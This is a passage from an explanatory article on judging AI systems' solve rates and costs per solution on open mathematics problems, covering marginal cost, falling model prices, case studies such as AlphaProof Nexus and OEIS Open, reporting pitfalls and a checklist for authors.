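mean spend = s × (cost given success) + (1 − s) × (cost of a failed search),

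where s is the solve rate. For K = 10, this gives 0.893 × $3.80 + 0.107 × $10 = $4.46.

A flattening curve on this axis therefore neither establishes nor rules out diminishing returns per dollar. Suppose ten attempts run side by side, and each takes exactly $1 to succeed or fail. Cancelling the others after a success saves nothing, so K attempts always cost K dollars. Both measures of cost are then $1, $3 and $10 for one, three and ten attempts, and returns do diminish, from 14 points per dollar to 6. The AlphaProof Nexus attempts ran in parallel and varied in length, so they could resemble either example.

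The claim of diminishing returns holds per subagent, since each added subagent raises the solve rate by less than the one before. Whether it also holds per dollar depends on the cost of the failed groups, which the figure leaves out. Returns per dollar most often diminish because the remaining problems get harder, but that cannot be the reason here because each panel covers only one problem.

A logarithmic cost axis can make steeply diminishing returns look like steady progress. A straight line on such an axis means that each doubling of the cost adds the same number of points to the success rate, so an extra dollar at $1,000 adds only a tenth as much as an extra dollar at $100.

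### Fixing the spend or fixing the score

Comparing two systems often means comparing two curves. A July 2026 note by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, sets out the main ways to do this. The usual one is to fix the spend and compare scores. Another is to fix the score and compare how much each system must spend to reach it. The two can give different impressions, as in this invented example:

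| Spend per problem | Larch | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30% | 10% |
| $100 | 45% | 45% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 75% |

At $10 per problem, Larch's success rate is three times Maple's. At $100 they are equal, and at $1,000 Maple's is far higher. Larch is cheaper for a target of 30%, but only Maple reaches 75%, so Larch's cost for that target is undefined. A single number for each system would hide the fact that the curves cross, which is the most useful thing to know about them.

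A score at a fixed spend is good enough when the curves flatten early, as METR points out, but less useful when they are still rising. Some evaluators instead increase the spend until each system's score plateaus and report that score, which works only if the score does plateau.

Cost at a fixed score may not capture all the progress between generations of models. It would if each new model made every score cheaper by the same factor, but METR doubts this, because newer models also seem to reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price. Tests by McFadyen and colleagues support that doubt, since newer models solved more FrontierMath problems without clearly using fewer tokens on each.

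The same plot can include human results. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. Its diagrams show agents ahead on small budgets and people ahead on large ones, which METR thinks is accurate for most tasks today. If the agent is better at every budget, the horizon has no finite value, but the two can still be compared by the ratio of their costs at a fixed score.

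### Choosing a point

Someone who wants to use a plot to make a decision can work through it in this order:

1. Identify the axes. The cost could be a budget cap, mean spend, cost given success or cost per solve, and the scale could be logarithmic.
2. Check the denominator (all problems or only solved ones) and what the cost leaves out.
3. Ask whether the gaps are larger than the error, both in the solve rate and in the cost.
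4. For each step along the frontier, divide the extra cost by the extra solves to get the marginal cost.
5. Keep moving to more expensive options while the marginal cost is below the value of a solve, and stop where the two are equal.

For the four systems at the start of this section, moving from Ash to Elm costs an extra $150 per problem and raises the solve rate by 40 percentage points, so each extra solve costs $375. If a solve is worth $300, Ash makes a profit of $70 per problem. Elm is also profitable, since its average cost per solve is $250, but it makes only $40 per problem. Elm is the better choice only when a solve is worth more than $375, and neither is worth running when a solve is worth less than $125. Birch is not the best choice at any value.

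METR expresses the same trade-off as an "expenditure-adjusted score", the score that would be equally valuable if it cost nothing. If every solve is worth v, the adjusted score is the largest value of s − x/v that the system can reach, where s is the solve rate and x is the mean spend. If a solve is worth $300, the adjusted score is 23% for Ash and 13% for Elm. If a solve is worth $1,000, it is 35% for Ash and 60% for Elm.

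The marginal rule also applies to First Proof's October results. The ProofCouncil harness solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at a cost of about $930 for each extra solve. That is the figure to compare with the value of a theorem, not the harness's average of $210. A two-problem gap is small enough to be luck.

METR recommends including every cost, and here that includes paying the referees. At the rates assumed earlier, grading ten proofs would cost about $7,500. If both systems submitted ten proofs, grading would raise Astra's cost per solve from $5 to about $1,080. It would add the same amount to both systems' totals, so the marginal cost of ProofCouncil's extra solves would not change.

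The rule needs adjusting when the value of success isn't proportional to the solve rate. As METR notes, going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. A mathematician with a list of conjectures may value each proof separately, but someone who needs a single system to work every time would value the last few percentage points highly.

The best point can also differ from problem to problem. METR describes a measure that picks the cheapest model or human expert for each problem. For the six Erdős problems in the figure, this would mean using the full agent on 138 and 125 and one of the simpler versions on the other four. That would cost less than using any single agent on all six, but nobody could have done it without knowing beforehand which agent was cheapest for each problem.

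### Dating a frontier

A cost-success frontier should be dated, because cheaper and better models can dominate every point on the plot within months. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

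The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

If the 13-fold rate applied to open problems, a proof that cost $300 in May 2026, when the AlphaProof Nexus paper came out, would cost about $75 in December. This is only a rough guide, because none of the five benchmarks consists of open problems. A different harness can also lower the cost. In the earlier comparison, h1 used the same Gemini model as both versions of AlphaProof Nexus but had a lower cost given success because its harness was different.

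Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given score fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They fitted the trend to models that were on the frontier when released. The 90% intervals are wide, at 2.4- to 11.5-fold for GPQA Diamond and 5- to 26-fold for competition mathematics. For software repairs, with only 13 data points, the interval includes no price decline.

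Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks *rose* by 3- to 18-fold per year. Both trends can hold because the first is for a fixed score and the second is for the best score, which keeps rising. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result costs ten times more. For GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. The rise in cost is less certain than the fall because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

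Buyers get the savings only if they switch models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) followed the list prices of thousands of models from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices for the same model fell by only about 7% per year. Adjusted for the growing ability of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about 40% per year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. That is much slower than Epoch AI's rate, but Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest option that reaches a given score. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, and says that the data on tasks are too limited to test Epoch AI's result.

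Falling prices also make waiting an option. If prices fall 13-fold per year, a search that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year, which is a good reason to put off a problem that current systems can already solve and that isn't urgent. A problem that no system can solve yet has no current price that could fall. Its first solution may well come from a long run of the newest model, and such runs have been getting more expensive.

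## Checking a published solve rate or cost per solution

A published claim is often a single figure, such as "solved for a few hundred dollars", without a plot. To check it, a reader needs to know how many problems and attempts the figure covers, and whether it includes the money spent on failures.

### What announcements leave out

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements also often omit the number of attempts, the computing power used, the human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. The essay is based on his AI lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. A few months before the lecture, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted him on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

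A count of solved problems means little without the number tried. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). A reader couldn't tell from those numbers alone that the model had solved only about 9% of the problems it tried.

The number of attempts matters just as much for a single problem. Garry's List describes a problem that the mathematician Naskręcki built to defeat AI. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on it eleven times, and one run succeeded. That single success shows that GPT-5.4 can solve the problem, but leaves its success rate very uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 41% per attempt.

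A headline result can leave out human help. AlphaProof Nexus helped settle a question from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. Tsoukalas and colleagues explain that the system first solved a version Green had not intended. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, which the team stated formally and the system proved correct.

Some reported solutions are not new. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved within months, mostly by finding existing results. A new proof can also be close to old work. After AlphaProof Nexus solved two parts of Erdős problem 12, it turned out that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered both.

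Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős gives every model the same problems and budget. They also say that announcements rarely compare models this way, so it is unclear whether an older model could have matched the announced result.

### The AlphaProof Nexus campaign

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős statements at a cost of "a few hundred dollars per problem". At $300 each, the nine solved problems would come to $2,700 and all 353 to about $106,000. But the published figures come only from successful reruns on the nine solved problems, so neither total is the cost of the campaign. The team says the figures do not capture "the full cost of discovery" and that finding the tractable problems was "a significant computational investment".

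The campaign's total is not in the paper, but the effect of the failures is easy to work out. If a successful search costs s and a failed one costs f, the cost per solve is

(9s + 344f) / 9 ≈ s + 38f.

With s at $300, this gives:

| Cost of a failed search | Spending on the 344 failures | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $34,400 | $4,100 |
| $300 | $103,200 | $11,800 |
| $1,000 | $344,000 | $38,500 |
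| $3,000 | $1,032,000 | $115,000 |

The cost of a successful attempt has little effect on the last column. Doubling it to $600 adds only $300, while each extra dollar spent per failed attempt adds $38.

A failed search ran for 3,000 episodes, and the model could make up to 90 edits in each one. A failure would cost $300 at 10 cents per episode and $3,000 at $1. Successful searches stop early, so a failure probably cost more than a typical success. The first row is therefore unlikely, and the cost per solve was probably above $10,000, at least 30 times the headline figure.

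In other respects, this campaign is easier to audit than most. Rather than choosing problems itself, the team ran every Erdős statement that volunteers had added to the Formal Conjectures collection by early February 2026. It stated its stopping rule, and experts checked the meaning of each statement after a solve. The same paper gives less information about other results. In algebraic geometry, the team says that the system solved two of four open problems. In quantum optics, it says that the system resolved "multiple conjectures", but not how many it tried.

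The count of nine is also slightly high, because it includes both parts of problem 12 and the second part implies the first. The system did find the two solutions separately.

### OEIS Open

The same team ran AlphaProof Nexus on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini picked 500 of 2,649 open conjectures and translated them into Lean. After the team dropped eight for technical reasons, the system proved 44 of the remaining 492.

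In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose models with a few simple tools. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a $50 cap. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, resolving 147 conjectures (30%) at an average of $10 per resolved conjecture.

That $10 is cost given success. If all 345 failures ran to the cap, the total was

345 × $50 + 147 × $10 = $18,720,

or about $127 per solve. Adamczewski does not report the actual total. However, the agent kept working until it succeeded or hit a limit, and the limit it hit was typically the spending cap, so the true figure is probably close to $127.

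The same calculation changes the order of the three models:

| Model | Resolved | Average cost of a success | Cost per solve if every failure cost $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 | $127 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 | about $148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 | about $187 |

GPT-5.5 looks cheapest when the average covers only successes. With failures included, Claude Opus 4.8 is probably cheaper, because it had fewer of them.

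Much of the money went on the last few solves. Adamczewski found that the solve rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, a $5 cap would have resolved about 20% of the conjectures at no more than $25 per solve. Raising the cap to $50 would have added about 49 solves at more than $300 each. This is a rough estimate, partly because the models knew their budgets and might have worked differently with a $5 budget.

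Adamczewski also estimates that the best current models would resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200 each, "up from the 147 resolved at $50". The two figures differ in both budget and model. The estimate of 216 is based on Claude Fable 5, which scored 44% on a random sample of 100 conjectures. It beat the older models by only a few percentage points on that sample, so most of the increase probably comes from the larger budget.

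### Comparing 147 with 44

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved more than three times as many of these conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, at a cost Adamczewski calls similar. AlphaProof Nexus's developers estimated in correspondence that it cost roughly $10 per resolved conjecture, and up to about $50 for the hardest few. Both figures exclude failures, and AlphaProof Nexus had more of them. If its failed searches also cost $50 each, its cost per solve would be about $519.

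Adamczewski takes the result as a sign that simple harnesses work well. The earlier comparison between h1 and AlphaProof Nexus is better evidence for that, because both used the same Gemini model. Here the models differ as well as the harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.8 came out three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus.

The two counts were also checked differently. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted only proofs that a manual review found to be new and correctly formalized. Adamczewski did not review the formal statements again, and expects that some are faulty. One of them concerns sequence A145062. The conjecture is that two sequences match, but the Lean version defines the second in terms of the first, so the proof is immediate. It cost $3. A stricter proof checker reduced the total from 147 to 144.

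These faults are unlikely to explain the gap. Even if a third of the 147 were worthless, 98 would remain, more than twice as many as AlphaProof Nexus proved.

The 30% is not a reliable estimate for open problems in general, because Gemini had selected conjectures that looked suitable for automated proof and were not famous. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. A conjecture that few people have tried may be open only because nobody has spent a week on it. On the much harder FrontierMath Erdős problems, the cost per solve was about $10,000.

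### How a 20% solve rate becomes 35%

Some reporting practices inflate a result even when every solve is genuine. Suppose a system has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems.

| What the team does | Average solve rate it publishes |
|---|---|
| Reports one run | 20% |
| Makes five runs and reports the best as if it were the only one | 35% |
| Repeats the run until it solves at least three problems, then reports only the last one | 35% |
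| Retries each failure once and reports the result as a single attempt | 36% |

The reported cost is wrong as well. In the second row, the team paid for five runs but would report the cost of one. In the third, it paid for about three runs on average.

The 36% in the last row is a correct pass@2 and is misleading only if someone calls it pass@1 or compares it with another system's solve rate from a single run.

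Stopping when a result looks good biases the published rate much less if the team includes the earlier data. Suppose the team stops after ten problems if it has solved at least three, and otherwise tries ten more and reports all twenty. The average published rate is then 22%. Most of the bias in the third row comes from discarding the disappointing runs.

Tuning a system on the test problems is harder to detect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a mild case on a benchmark of visual puzzles. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. Those puzzles were meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much of the score came from it. ARC Prize also tested two configurations, one of which used about 172 times as much computing power as the other, and it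 required any reported result to include cost.

Tuning a system on open problems can raise its solve rate above what it would achieve on new problems, even though a proof checker prevents tuning from creating false proofs. The tuning runs also cost money. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose two of their search settings "empirically based on observed performance", without saying which problems they used.

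### Rybin's estimates

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture said that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Nine days after the announcement, Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimated that the solution had cost less than $100. The calculation goes as follows:

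1. OpenAI published about 120 pages of summarized reasoning.
2. If the summary is 20 times shorter than the original, the original had 2,400 pages, or at most 2 million tokens.
3. At $50 per million tokens, that costs $100.

The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimated cost rises in proportion to it. The price per token is also an assumption. At GPT-5.5 Pro's public price of $270 per million tokens, Rybin calculates a cost of $540. "Less than $100" is therefore not a firm upper limit, even for the run that succeeded.

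The larger problem is that the estimate covers only that run. OpenAI (2026) says it tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", without saying how many. If the collection had 100 problems, each cost $100 to attempt, and the model solved only this one, the cost per solution was $10,000. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* raises the suspicion that OpenAI tried many open problems until the model solved one.

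OpenAI measured the model's success rate on the unit distance problem only after checking the proof. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the model succeeded about half the time at the largest token budget. At that budget, someone who already knew which problem to try would need about two attempts on average. The success rate does not account for the cost of finding that problem. The same article reports that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint. Part of OpenAI's success may therefore have come from running its model on the right problem.

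Rybin's note also contains an arithmetic slip. It gives the cost of a more elaborate search, with parallel runs and repeated checking, as $1.80 × 10 × 20 × 10 = $360. The correct product is $3,600.

The second estimate is that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. Rybin does not show how many problems or solves this is based on. A rate that low takes a lot of data to measure precisely. Even four solves in 1,000 problems would give a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.0%.

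Other published rates are higher, but they measure different things. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites success rates of 1% to 2% from a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. On the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution, so the verified rate could be much lower. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of its Erdős statements, but used up to 3,000 episodes on each. Rybin's 0.4% is plausible for a single attempt, but the note doesn't establish it.

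The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on what the 0.4% refers to. If the model reliably solves 0.4% of problems and never solves the rest, 250 attempts at each problem will still solve only 0.4% of them. If it has a 0.4% chance on every problem, 250 attempts at each will solve 63%. Rybin thinks the first reading is mostly right but wants more experiments. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős problems also support the first reading, since it solved two of them nearly every time and never solved most of the others.

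### A checklist

The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics published in June 2026, asks authors to include a section disclosing their tools and computing resources. Tao calls the declaration an excellent starting point. For a solve rate or a cost, authors should:

- fix the list of problems before starting, then publish all of it and explain how they chose it
- report every attempt, including crashes and retries, with its cap and outcome
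- give total spending with failures included, along with the token counts and prices behind it
- describe any human help, such as hints or corrections to a formal statement
- search the literature again after a solve, using the ideas in the proof
- say which problems they used to develop the system.

When some of this is missing, readers can still do a few checks:

- If a cost is "per solved problem", assume that it leaves out failures. Multiply the number of failures by the cap, add the cost of the successes and divide by the number of solves.
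- If there is no cap, work out how the cost per solve changes with the cost of a failure, as for AlphaProof Nexus above.
- Before comparing two systems, check that they had the same problems, budget and proof checker. To compare harnesses, the model must be the same too.

A negative result needs the same details, especially in a safety evaluation. Suppose a model fails in all of n independent attempts to break into a network. From the limit given earlier for a run of failures, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) per attempt, it follows that for an attacker who can make m attempts of the same kind, the 95% upper limit on the chance of at least one success is

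1 − 0.05^(m/n).

If an evaluator makes 100 attempts at $100 each and all of them fail, the upper limit on the chance of success is 3% for an attacker with $100 and 26% for one with $1,000. For an attacker with $10,000, the same amount the evaluator spent, the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Lowering the limit to 5% for an attacker with ten attempts would take 585 failures, at a cost of $58,500.

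The evaluator can therefore report that this model, with this harness, did not break into this network in 100 attempts of up to $100 each. That result supports a claim of safety only against attackers with far smaller budgets and no better tools. It is little evidence of how a single $10,000 attempt would do, since one long attempt may get further than a hundred short ones. The evaluator would also need to run a new test for any new model or harness.
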